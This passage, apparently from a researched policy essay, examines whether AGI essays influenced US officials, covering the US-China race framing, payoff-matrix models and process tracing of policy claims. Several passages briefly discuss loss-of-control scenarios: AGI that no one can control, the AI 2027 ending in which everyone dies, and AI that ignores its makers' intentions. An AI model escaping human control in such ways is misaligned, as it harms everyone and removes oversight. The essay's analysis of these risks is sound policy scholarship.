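The survey's evidence on how well the government understands AI comes from optional written answers about the biggest gap in the national security community's understanding. Because the question asked for a gap, critical answers were to be expected. The most common criticism was that officials underestimated how fast AI was moving. One respondent wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," and another said that the security establishment "does not yet feel the AGI".

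"Feel the AGI" is slang from OpenAI, popularized by Ilya Sutskever when he was chief scientist there. Its use in an anonymous answer shows that the industry's vocabulary had reached at least one respondent. This resembles the fourth level of evidence, borrowed wording, but there is no way to tell whether the respondent was an official or where they picked up the phrase.

Other respondents distrusted the industry. One warned that officials who lack technical knowledge become "overly reliant on industry claims", which lets companies shape policy for profit. Several opposed a Manhattan Project because it would deepen the dependence on a few firms, and preferred that government and companies share information. A minority rejected the whole framework of AGI and superintelligence, and one of them accused companies of manipulating the definitions to attract investment. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues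 used language models to help sort these answers and then read them in full. They give few counts, so the relative size of these groups is uncertain.

On regulation, the headline figure is that 93% favoured some kind of standard. It comes from an optional section on cybersecurity that 42 people answered, and it concerns AI's cyber risks only. They disagreed about the form:

- 36% wanted basic federal rules with additions for each industry.
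- 31% wanted separate standards for each industry.
- 26% wanted mandatory federal requirements across all industries.

The Institute for Security and Technology's press release reported this as 93% support for "mandatory regulations", although only the last option, which about 11 people chose, included the word "mandatory" in its description. On arms control, a question the whole sample answered, 61% thought the United States should pursue agreements on AI-enabled weapons and 10% opposed them.

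The Future of Life Institute's involvement deserves some suspicion, because the institute campaigns on AI risk. Hamza Chaudhry, who leads its work on AI and national security, spoke on the launch panel and called the results a "wake up call for policymakers". As a funder, the institute could influence which questions the researchers ask and which answers they publicise, but it is less likely to have influenced the answers themselves. Two of the four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in such surveys, and the full document includes the results that don't help the campaign, such as the 39% who judged the risk to be within their limit.

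### Seeing a model work

Officials can also form beliefs about AI by seeing what it can do. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press in October 2023 that the president had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, and had heard how software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. He described Biden as "impressed and alarmed". Reed added that the president had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain. Reed is a named witness to the film's effect on Biden, and by that standard the effect is at least as well documented as that of *Situational Awareness* on anyone in government.

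Some demonstrations came from people who worked with the AI companies. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist who had tested Claude for Anthropic, brought a box of test tubes to a briefing for White House officials. According to Bloomberg, the tubes held ingredients for a pathogen that could start a pandemic, and a chatbot had told him what to include. Officials could find this frightening without accepting any theory of the intelligence explosion. The demonstration was evidence of what a model could already do, but not of when AGI would arrive.

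A demonstration of a new kind of model is closer to evidence about the future. The Information reported that in the summer of 2024 OpenAI showed national security officials the reasoning technology it released that September as o1. *Situational Awareness* was circulating in the same months. An official who became convinced that summer that AI was about to improve rapidly might have read Aschenbrenner's prediction that models would learn to think for longer, or might have watched a model do it. Officials have the same reason to be cautious about demonstrations as about the essays, because companies choose what to show, but most people find a demonstration more convincing.

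Government tests are a more independent source of information. In 2024 the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons began testing whether Claude would reveal dangerous nuclear information, and a new institute at the Commerce Department tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. Respondents to the 2026 survey still complained that the government could not check the companies' claims for itself.

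Intelligence agencies are a more likely source of officials' beliefs about China than of their beliefs about AGI. In their public threat assessment of March 2025, the agencies wrote that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace America as the most influential AI power by 2030. A reader could conclude from this that the contest is urgent without any forecast of what AI will be able to do by 2030. The classified assessments may contain more. Buchanan and Sullivan presumably read them for years, but neither could publicly cite them as a reason for his views.

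### A forum in the Capitol

Think tanks also summarize the texts for people who will not read them. On 18 September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a research group founded by veterans of the Manhattan Project, gathered about 80 people in the Capitol to discuss AGI. Democratic congressmen Bill Foster of Illinois and Ted Lieu of California attended, along with experts from RAND and other institutions. The Future of Life Institute paid for this event too.

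The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) includes the papers that its staff wrote for participants beforehand. One lists *Situational Awareness* among five proposals for a large government role, alongside the U.S.-China commission's proposed Manhattan Project, and summarizes it in one sentence about a government-led project. Another describes the deterrence idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*. These papers are good evidence of circulation, and better than Goldman's because the document survives, but a participant could have discussed both texts that day without having read either.

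The papers were more balanced than the essays. They presented both the case for a rapid intelligence explosion and the view that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread slowly, as electricity did, and explained how policy should differ depending on which view a policymaker accepts. They also noted that METR's two-hour figure is for tasks that models complete only half the time, a qualification Hammond had left out when he testified to the House the day before.

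The participants spoke under a rule that forbids attributing remarks, so the record does not show what Foster or Lieu thought. Some participants warned against basing policy on any one forecast of when AGI would arrive. More of them agreed that the government should plan early and take steps, such as war games, that would be useful whatever the date. Several doubted that a Manhattan Project for AI was feasible. Both congressmen had taken an interest in the subject well before the forum. Foster is a physicist, and in January 2023 Lieu introduced a resolution on AI that ChatGPT wrote for him.

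## The criticism that these texts made AI a race

Many critics of these essays accept that AI may soon become very powerful. They object that the authors presented its arrival as a contest between America and China, which the critics consider both inaccurate and dangerous. The objection combines three claims, and a reader could accept one and reject the others:

1. The texts describe a race to AGI between America and China that does not exist.
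2. American officials adopted this description.
3. Adopting it makes the race real, because each country sees the other's haste as a threat and speeds up.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk and governance, is one of the most persistent critics. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". One of his co-authors reports in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* that he calls the race for a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" because it could become self-fulfilling. The article mostly blames AI companies and investors, but it names *Situational Awareness* and *Machines of Loving Grace* among the texts that spread the story.

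### What China's government wants from AI

In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, wrote in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent, and that its top leaders had not made AGI a national goal. The government mainly wanted companies to adopt AI, so that the economy would depend less on cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI. They thought the real race was between American companies, which used the fear of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

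Kyle Chan told the House select committee much the same in April 2026. He said China was racing to make models more efficient, get more people using them, and build AI into robots, cars and other machines, but its policymakers were not aiming at AGI. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft had spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. But Chinese companies have less capital and cannot freely buy the best chips, so their spending depends on those limits as well as on their goals.

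Official plans are better evidence of what the Chinese government intends. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This may be a weaker commitment to AGI than it seems, because the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would probably require.

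There is some evidence on the other side. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the Bank of China's announcement of a trillion-yuan investment and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to America for security reasons. If the Chinese government worries about what its researchers might reveal abroad, it evidently thinks their work is strategically important, though it could think so without believing in AGI.

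Chinese scientists also disagree with Silicon Valley about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs an AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, both argue that AGI must be able to act in the physical world. Robots and other "embodied AI" are a priority in China's five-year plan and a target for a new $138 billion national venture fund. Chan presents this spending as an alternative to pursuing AGI. If Zhu and Yao are right, some of it might lead to AGI, and analysts who count only chips and datacentres would miss that.

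Rendall and colleagues conclude that China is not obviously trying to beat America to superintelligence, "at any rate in public", and they see nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. A hidden programme is possible, but it would need a very large number of chips, and China is short of them. The evidence that Beijing has not made AGI a priority is therefore fairly strong. It is certainly stronger than the U.S.-China commission's evidence for a race, which Lovely called "threadbare" in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* on the day the commission reported. But Beijing's current priorities give little indication of what it would do if its leaders came to believe that AGI was close.

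### Competition without a finish line

Other critics think the word "race" is wrong even if both countries are trying hard. A Lawfare article points out that a race has a finish line, whereas countries will go on improving military AI indefinitely. Knowledge of AI also spreads quickly, so the leading country cannot keep its methods to itself for long.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, broaden the basis for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They discuss arms races alongside accidents, misuse and misalignment, and argue that treating AI as a normal technology calls for very different remedies for all of them. They want governments to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient, and they warn that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence could make matters much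 worse. If they are right that AI will spread slowly, a country that builds the best model six months early gains little, because its companies and armed forces will need years to use it.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei would reply that AI will soon speed up AI research, so a six-month lead could matter a great deal. Whether the race has a finish line therefore depends mostly on whether an intelligence explosion will happen. Evidence about Chinese policy cannot settle that question, so a critic could be right about Beijing's plans and still be wrong about how much a lead would matter.

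Some authors think the competition exists regardless of what anyone writes about it. A Hoover Institution (2026) working paper describes two "barely controlled AI races", one between a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* goes further, saying that Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe but that each is more afraid of the other getting it first. The Chinese plans do not support this description of Beijing, although the description fits some American officials well.

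Part of the disagreement is about which race people mean. RAND lists five: to develop AGI, to gain military power from AI, to adopt AI across the economy, to dominate the global market for it, and to manage its risks. The critics are probably right that China has not entered the race to develop AGI, but it is plainly competing with the United States in several of the others.

### The race before the essays

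The idea of an AI race with China was at least seven years old when Aschenbrenner published, so it cannot have originated in these essays. Most of the events in the table come from Transformer's history of the idea.

| Date | Who | What they said or did | What was at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | China's government | Published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 | Leadership in AI generally |
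| 2017 | Sam Altman | Told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" | AGI |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg | Told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave America behind | Commercial technology |
| 2021 | National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt | Asked for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chip-making tools | Economic and military strength |
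| September 2022 | Jake Sullivan | Said America should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies | Chips, biotechnology and clean energy |

Altman's warning most closely resembles the later essays. According to the New Yorker, he told the officials that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the Chinese project "was just being used as a sales pitch". Officials had therefore heard the most dramatic version of the story, and at least one had dismissed it, long before *Situational Awareness* was published.

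By April 2023, talk of a race had gone from "a sporadic talking point to an increasingly institutionalized position", according to the AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race*. Companies were using such talk to resist competition law and privacy rules. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) puts more of the responsibility on governments, finding that officials and policy commentators drove the framing because they saw AI, which has both civilian and military uses, as vital to national security. These explanations are compatible, since a warning about China is more useful to the company making it when officials are already worried.

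The essays did add a predicted date for AGI and the claim that whoever reached it first might stay ahead permanently. Officials in Washington may have already heard these ideas, and the essays may have given them a fuller version. Transformer reports that belief in short timelines, a sudden take-off and a decisive advantage became popular in American policy circles after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

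### Which race officials adopted

American officials do talk about AI as a race. In January 2025 Axios reported that President Biden's senior staff had calculated every move on AI "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". Trump's AI Action Plan, published that July, has "Winning the Race" in its title. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, quotes the plan's statement that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race".

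But the two administrations meant different things by winning. Biden's officials worried about AGI and tried to keep chips from China. David Sacks defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", and did not believe AGI was imminent. Selling H200 chips to Chinese companies makes sense if the aim is to win customers, but very little sense if it is to reach AGI first. Rendall and colleagues take those sales as a sign that Washington has not been racing consistently either.

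Trump's officials therefore adopted the word "race" without the forecast that made the race so urgent in the essays. Biden's officials came closer to the essays' view of the race, but they had imposed the main chip controls before any of the essays appeared.

The word has been especially useful to opponents of regulation. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety testing of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Supporters of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws used the same argument, and one of their advertisements said "we can't let China get the upper hand", according to Lawfare. OpenAI's submission on the government's Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every request, including looser copyright rules. These arguments don't depend on AGI being close, and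 companies would probably have made them even if nobody had written *Situational Awareness*.

### How a belief can start a race

The most serious criticism is that calling AI a race can make it one. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an anthology from the Bennett School of Public Policy, argues that this risk matters more than whether the description is accurate, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. Its contributors include the war historian Lawrence Freedman and Taro Kono, a former Japanese foreign minister.

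A simple game shows how this could happen. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes superintelligence as a "trust dilemma", in which both countries would prefer that nobody raced, but neither wants to be the only one holding back. The first number in each cell is America's payoff, and higher numbers are better.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
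| **America races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(The published table gives the 2 to the country that holds back alone. This must be a slip, because holding back would then be best whatever the rival did, which contradicts the paper's own argument.)

If America expects China to hold back, it should do the same, because a payoff of 10 is better than 2. If it expects China to race, it should race, because 1 is better than 0. Only America's belief about China differs between the two cases, while the technology and both countries' preferences stay the same. China faces the same choice, so if either country wrongly believes the other will race, both could end up racing.

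America will rarely be certain. Suppose it thinks that China will hold back with probability *p*. Its expected results are:

Hold back: 10*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 10*p*

Race: 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Holding back is better when 10*p* > 1 + *p*, or when *p* is above 1/9 (about 11%). With these numbers, even a very suspicious government should hold back. Katzke and Futerman argue on similar grounds that a treaty could work without perfect inspectors.

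But the numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how bad it would be to fall behind. If that outcome scores −7 instead of 0, America should hold back only when it thinks China is more likely than not to do the same. At −71, America would have to be over 90% sure. An essay can therefore push a government towards racing by persuading it either that China is racing or that losing would be a catastrophe. Aschenbrenner argued both, and wrote that "the free world's very survival" would be at stake. Evidence that China isn't racing doesn't rebut his claim about how bad losing would be.

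The authors also disagree about what the winner would get. In the next table, only the 2 comes from a published model. The 12 and the 0 illustrate how Aschenbrenner and Max Tegmark reason.

| View | Result for a country that races alone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | 2, much worse than if neither raced | Depends on what the rival will do |
| Aschenbrenner | 12, better than if neither raced | Race, whatever the rival does |
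| Tegmark | 0, as for everyone else if anyone succeeds | Racing never helps |

Within a week of Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who helped found the Future of Life Institute, attacked its plan for a coalition of democracies in *The Hopium Wars*. He called the race to AGI a "suicide race", which both sides lose if either one builds it, because he thought people were closer to building AGI than to controlling it. In an arms race, he wrote, the winner ends up better off than the loser. He proposed that each country set safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as it does for medicines and aircraft. Companies could then sell AI tools that people know how to control, but could not sell AGI until they had quantified its risks.

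A commenter suggested that the two men disagree because Amodei may think permanent dictatorship is much more likely than losing control of AI, in which case letting a dictatorship win would be the greater danger. Tegmark replied that building AGI would still be crazy for either country if nobody had a convincing plan to control it. Another reader noticed that Tegmark's own plan also has a weakness, because controllable tools may help someone build a system that people can't control.

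### How China has responded

Tegmark predicted that the West pursuing Amodei's strategy "virtually guarantees that China will too". The best evidence for such a reaction comes from chips. Chan told the select committee that American restrictions, first on Huawei under Trump and then on chips in 2022 and 2023, "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear". He said that China was now running a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make its own chips. China was already trying to build its own chip industry, and the restrictions accelerated that effort. The episode shows that Chinese officials speed up when they feel threatened, but they were reacting to trade restrictions rather than to an essay.

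There is little direct evidence of how Chinese readers received the essays. Global Times called Amodei's September 2026 essay a "Cold War manual". A paper published by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a leading university in Beijing, calls the idea of an AI race "deeply misleading" and says that this idea creates incentives that conflict with safety. Neither accepts that China is in a race to AGI or calls for it to go faster. But Chinese writers have an obvious reason to sound peaceful in public, and the people who set policy may not share their views.

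A remark from the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai fits the critics' theory better. The first line of the American Action Plan, released a few days before the conference opened, said that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. American race talk may do harm by weakening the case for caution in Beijing, even if it never inspires a crash programme there. However, this is only one person's account, and it concerns a government document rather than the essays and scenarios.

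The critics also have to explain why talk of a race has not yet caused one. American executives and officials have talked about a race since 2017, yet the same critics say that China still isn't racing to AGI. They could reply that US policy has been too inconsistent to frighten China into racing. A more convincing answer is that China's leaders do not seem to expect AGI soon, so warnings about who will build it first would give them little reason to race.

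If so, the forecasts in these essays may be more dangerous than the talk of a race. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* pointed out in August 2024 that American rhetoric also reaches China, and warned about what China's leaders would do if they came to believe that falling behind in AI would be permanent. An essay that persuaded them that AGI was two years away could lead them to believe this even if it never mentioned China.

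### Texts that urge a race and texts that warn against one

The criticism fits some of these texts much better than others. Situational Awareness plainly urges America to win, partly so that it can use some of its lead to make AI safer. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes that China would not attack before America succeeded and that America could then make Beijing accept its terms with tolerable losses. The plan also assumes that the American government would use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that under Trump. They add that superintelligence could help an American dictator as easily as a Chinese one.

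In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei also urges democracies to get ahead, though by September 2026 he wanted the whole field to slow down. *Superintelligence Strategy* is harder to classify, because Hendrycks and colleagues want America to compete but also compare several powers gambling on an AI they might not control to "global Russian roulette".

The criticism applies least to *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* predicts a race without endorsing one, as *Against racing to AGI* acknowledges, and everyone dies in its race ending. Critics can still argue that a story may spread an idea its writers reject. The characters in *AI 2027* keep going because they believe they will otherwise "catastrophically lose to China", in a passage that Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes. A reader who finds those characters sensible could finish the story more worried about China.

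### What officials took from the texts

If officials adopted the idea of a race but ignored the warning that came with it, writers who wanted to prevent a race would have helped start one. Some of the cases already described seem to fit this pattern. The U.S.-China commission proposed racing to AGI without saying how anyone would control it. Ritchie Torres called for the urgency of the Manhattan Project, then turned to tax credits. Asked about a pause, Vance wondered whether China would pause too.

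Other cases do not fit the criticism. At the same House hearing, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Nathaniel Moran talked about both beating China and the risk of losing control of AI. Vance's 2026 objections to slowing down were mostly about monopoly and panic. Sacks and Sriram Krishnan rejected the forecast but still wanted America to win.

Most officials probably believed in a race already, rather than "keeping" the idea from these texts. Vance is the only one of them known to have read one, and Washington had been worrying about Chinese AI for years. The warning probably did little to change officials' minds until the break-in at Hugging Face.

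Officials could read these texts correctly and still treat AI as a race. Government offices already exist that can help them try to beat China by tightening export rules, speeding up datacentre permits or opposing new regulations. To act on the texts' warning, officials would need a test that shows whether an AI system is under control, or a treaty that inspectors can verify, and no office in Washington can yet supply either.

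## Testing claims that an essay changed policy

People who blame these texts for an AI race and people who credit them with alerting Washington both claim that officials acted differently because of something they read. That is hard to show, as historians find with every influential book. Political scientists often use process tracing, in which they take a single case, work out what the record should show if each explanation were true, and then check it.

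### Four kinds of evidence

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted the evidence into four kinds in 1997, and researchers still use his names.

A hoop test is one that a claim must pass to remain plausible. If an essay changed a rule, the officials who wrote the rule must have had a chance to encounter its argument before they decided. Failing this test rules out the claim, but passing it proves little because thousands of people had the same chance. A smoking gun, such as an email telling the drafters to follow the essay, nearly proves a claim. Even when an essay did change a rule, there is usually no such email, so failing to find one weakens the claim only slightly. A straw in the wind, such as a phrase shared by the essay and a memo, makes a claim slightly more or less likely. Doubly decisive evidence, which confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest, is rare, and researchers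 usually have to assemble it from several weaker pieces.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, puts this in numbers:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

The percentages in this table are invented to show how differently the four kinds affect someone who starts out 30% sure of a claim (odds of 3 to 7).

| Kind of evidence | Example | Chance of finding it if the claim is true / false | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
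|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | A memo shares a phrase with the essay | 60% / 40% | 39% | 22% |
| Hoop test | The drafters could have met the argument in time | 99% / 50% | 46% | 1% |
| Smoking gun | An email tells the drafters to follow the essay | 20% / 1% | 90% | 26% |
| Doubly decisive | Complete drafts and emails show the essay changing the text and nothing else doing so | 99% / 1% | 98% | Under 1% |

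If the claim that an essay changed policy is false, the chance of finding the same evidence anyway depends on what else could have produced it. A phrase shared by the essay and a policy document is very weak evidence if many people in Washington are using it. Researchers therefore list the rival explanations before they start and test each one the same way. Ruling out explanations until one remains works only if the correct explanation was on the list.

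Rival explanations can also both be true. A think tank and an essay might have pushed an official in the same direction, or the think tank might have sent the official the essay. If it did, evidence for one explanation also supports the other.

### Ideas that wait for an opening

John Kingdon, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, held 247 interviews with people in and around the federal government between 1976 and 1979, mostly about health and transport. His 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* describes three "streams" that run largely separately: officials notice problems, often because of a crisis; specialists circulate proposals, sometimes for years; and political conditions change with elections and the public mood. A proposal has its best chance when all three come together, which Kingdon calls a policy window. Windows usually close quickly, so advocates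 keep their favourite proposals ready and attach them to whatever problem comes up.

Kingdon thought looking for an idea's origin was futile, because every idea comes from earlier ones. He preferred to ask why an idea caught on when it did. An essay can supply a proposal or persuade people that they have a problem, but it seldom creates the opportunity to change policy by itself. In September 2026, Amodei had a proposal ready and the Hugging Face attack had drawn attention to a problem, but the president opposed slowing down.

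He also describes a long period of "softening up", in which speeches, papers and hearings get people used to an idea before anyone acts on it. Process tracing can easily miss this influence because it examines one decision at a time. An essay that made AGI a respectable subject for a congressional aide might matter a good deal even if no document shows its influence.

### A film and a directive

The 1983 film *WarGames* is about a teenager who breaks into a military computer while looking for computer games and nearly starts a nuclear war. Fifteen months after seeing it, President Ronald Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, a federal policy on protecting computers and communications. In his book *Dark Territory*, the journalist Fred Kaplan connects the film to the directive in an account that depends on five links.

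1. Reagan saw the film. Lawrence Lasker, one of its writers, had known the Reagans since childhood and asked Nancy Reagan's office to arrange a screening. Mark Weinberg, a White House press aide, watched it with them at Camp David on 4 June. Both men tell their stories in MEL Magazine's *Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*. The War Zone's *War Games, the Film That Inspired Reagan to Take Cybersecurity Seriously* points to the Reagan Library's list of films for the same date.
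2. He asked his officials about it. On 8 June he described the plot to a White House meeting and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could happen. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* quotes him as adding, "Could someone break into our most sensitive computers?" Kaplan used interviews with participants and Reagan Library documents, according to an extract from his New York Times article in The Loop's *‘WarGames’ and cybersecurity’s debt to a hollywood hack* (2016). Weinberg also recalls that Reagan mentioned the film to congressmen.
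3. The officials looked for an answer because he had asked. Vessey's staff passed the question to Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defence who had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA). A week after the meeting, Vessey told Reagan that the problem was much worse than he thought. This link depends on Kaplan, but he names the people involved.
4. The answer led to the directive. Kaplan writes that the question set off memos, working groups and studies, and that Latham took charge of the drafting.
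5. The directive dealt with the danger in the film. The signed text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), covers computers as well as communications.

The fourth link is the weakest, and a government document from that summer helps to test it. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) is an early draft with a CIA routing slip dated 7 September 1983. According to the slip, a National Security Council staffer had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, about twelve weeks after the screening. The slip contains a warning that including computers "significantly changes the scope" of the old policy.

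The timing and the new subject fit Kaplan's account, but neither the draft nor the slip mentions the film or Reagan's question. The NSA had its own reason to want the directive, since it wrote the first draft and gave itself a larger role in it. The rewrite of the 1977 policy might also have been routine.

The directive may also have had other causes. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND who advised the film's writers, had warned the Pentagon about computer break-ins for years. In August 1983 the press reported that young hackers from Milwaukee had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. One of them testified to a House subcommittee the next month. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), testimony from Congress's auditors, found the directive consistent with the main thrust of that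 subcommittee's recommendations. The break-ins and the subcommittee's concern could have led to a similar policy without the film.

The film almost certainly prompted Reagan's question, which probably made officials take computers more seriously that summer. It is less certain that the directive depended on the film. Kaplan's interviews are the main evidence for the chain from Vessey's answer to the working group, and participants may remember a good story as tidier than it was. The case is still strong, because a named official did something unusual straight after seeing the film, other people were present, and the people who answered him went on to write the policy.

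Kingdon's account fits this case well. Ware's warning had been available for years, and *WarGames* brought it to President Reagan, whom the Pentagon could not ignore. The technology lawyer Kevin Bankston makes much the same point in MEL Magazine.

The film reached the viewer its screenwriters would have wanted, but Reagan acted on the break-in that starts the plot. The resulting policy had little to do with the film's message, which Lasker says was to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The directive was about securing computers, and it put the NSA in charge of that work. Congress later passed a law to limit the NSA's power over civilian systems. Weinberg denies that any film influenced Reagan's views on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union, and says Reagan had settled them long before.

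The directive did have practical effects. It created a committee to develop policies under it, and the second in the series, the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information*, came out two years later, in 1986. MEL Magazine's claim that the committee was never formed because of privacy concerns therefore looks wrong.

### Did *Situational Awareness* produce the Manhattan Project proposal?

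The U.S.-China commission closed its report in October 2024, four months after Aschenbrenner published his essay, so the claim that the essay influenced the report passes the hoop test on timing. There is no known smoking-gun evidence for the claim, and no commissioner is on record as having read the essay. The case therefore lacks even the first link in the *WarGames* story, which was Reagan watching the film.

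The weaker evidence can still be put into numbers, as long as nobody mistakes them for measurements. All the percentages here are illustrative. Suppose someone starts out 30% sure that the essay produced the recommendation. Both texts compare an AGI programme to the Manhattan Project, and suppose this shared wording is twice as likely if the claim is true:

3/7 × 2 = 6/7, or 46%

The recommendation does not cite the essay. Suppose there is a 50% chance of no citation if the commissioners took the idea from Aschenbrenner, and a 95% chance if they did not:

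6/7 × (0.50 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 0.45, or 31%

The two pieces of evidence almost cancel out. Someone who started at 10% would finish at just over 10%, and someone who started at 60% would finish at 61%. The conclusion depends almost entirely on what the reader believed beforehand, which is a good reason to distrust anyone who sounds certain about this case.

Both estimates are also open to challenge. The commission's technology chapter has more than 500 notes, but none of its recommendations has one. USCC evidently does not give sources for its recommendations, so the missing citation is only weak evidence against the claim. If the chance of no citation were 90% instead of 50% when the claim is true, the final figure would be 45%. But the Manhattan Project is the obvious comparison for any urgent government technology programme, and Sam Altman had used it with intelligence officials in 2017. If the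 shared wording is only 1.2 times as likely when the claim is true, that figure falls back to about 33%.

The commission's existing views on technology could also explain its proposal for a crash programme for AGI, which commissioners might have made without reading anything by Aschenbrenner. At its hearing in February 2024, Jacob Helberg said that "Technology dominance should be our north star" and that parity with China would mean the West was losing. He described AI as a factory for intelligence that could solve any puzzle. In the published chapter, USCC presents China's atomic bomb project of the 1960s as an early example of the country's national technology programmes, and also asks Congress for large federal investments in quantum technology and biotechnology.

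But the hearing does not show that they already had the idea. Helberg's opening statement mentions neither AGI nor the Manhattan Project. The transcript names seven commissioners, and USCC does not list Michael Kuiken, who later said he had made the proposal. So the most useful question is what Kuiken read and heard between joining the commission and proposing it.

### Schmidt's blueprint

A policy change credited to *Situational Awareness* might instead reflect the work of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded after his national commission on AI finished. In May 2024, a month before the essay appeared, the think tank published a blueprint for American technology and foreign policy. The blueprint urged the country to devote its collective efforts to winning the race to AGI, and treated 2025 to 2030 as the time to secure America's lead. It also cited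 the Manhattan Project as an example of what government, universities and companies could do together.

In one respect, the commission's proposal is closer to the blueprint than to the essay. The commission wanted to give companies multiyear contracts, and the blueprint recommended partnerships between government and private companies, whereas Aschenbrenner expected the leading companies to merge under government control. Schmidt was also better placed to reach the commissioners, since he had chaired an earlier commission that advised Congress, while Aschenbrenner was 22 and had just been fired by OpenAI.

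The match isn't perfect, because the think tank wanted the government to fund safety work on misuse and on AI that does not follow its makers' intentions, and the commission's recommendation left this out. The think tank did, however, also think that risks should not dominate the discussion of AGI. There is also no public evidence that Kuiken or his colleagues read the blueprint, so the rival explanation currently has the same gap as the original claim.

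The blueprint does show that a well-connected Washington organisation was calling for a national effort to reach AGI before Aschenbrenner published, so the shared wording is weaker evidence of his influence. His essay could still have played a smaller role, since an aide who had seen the blueprint in May and the essay in June might have taken the idea more seriously because two unrelated authors had it. Schmidt later changed his advice, and in March 2025 he co-wrote the paper that argued against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence.

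### Did these texts produce the chip controls?

The claim that these texts led to the broad controls fails a hoop test, meaning it doesn't meet a condition it must meet to be true. The controls began in October 2022, before the earliest of the texts came out in June 2024, so no email or memoir could show that the texts led to them.

An older text, Daniel Kokotajlo's scenario of August 2021, predicted sweeping controls on AI chips 14 months before the Commerce Department imposed them. But it did not call for the controls, and no official is known to have read it before the rule came out. A good forecaster could have seen where policy was heading, since the first Trump administration had already cut off much of the Chinese company Huawei's chip supply and pressed the Dutch government to block exports of the most advanced chip-making machines.

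The official reasons for the 2022 rule did not depend on AGI either. The Commerce Department said it was worried about supercomputers that could help China design weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. Officials may have had other reasons they didn't publish, but if a belief in rapid AI progress, such as Ben Buchanan's, influenced the rule, that belief also came before the essays.

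A narrower claim is that the texts influenced later rules. The best candidate is the part of the January 2025 diffusion rule that restricted exports of advanced models' weights, because Aschenbrenner had written at length about protecting them from China. The rule came after his essay, but Reuters had reported in May 2024, before the essay was published, that the Commerce Department was considering controls on the most advanced proprietary models. RAND also published a long report on securing model weights that month. The essay could have strengthened the case for controls inside the department, but it was not the source of the idea.

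### Fellowships and funders

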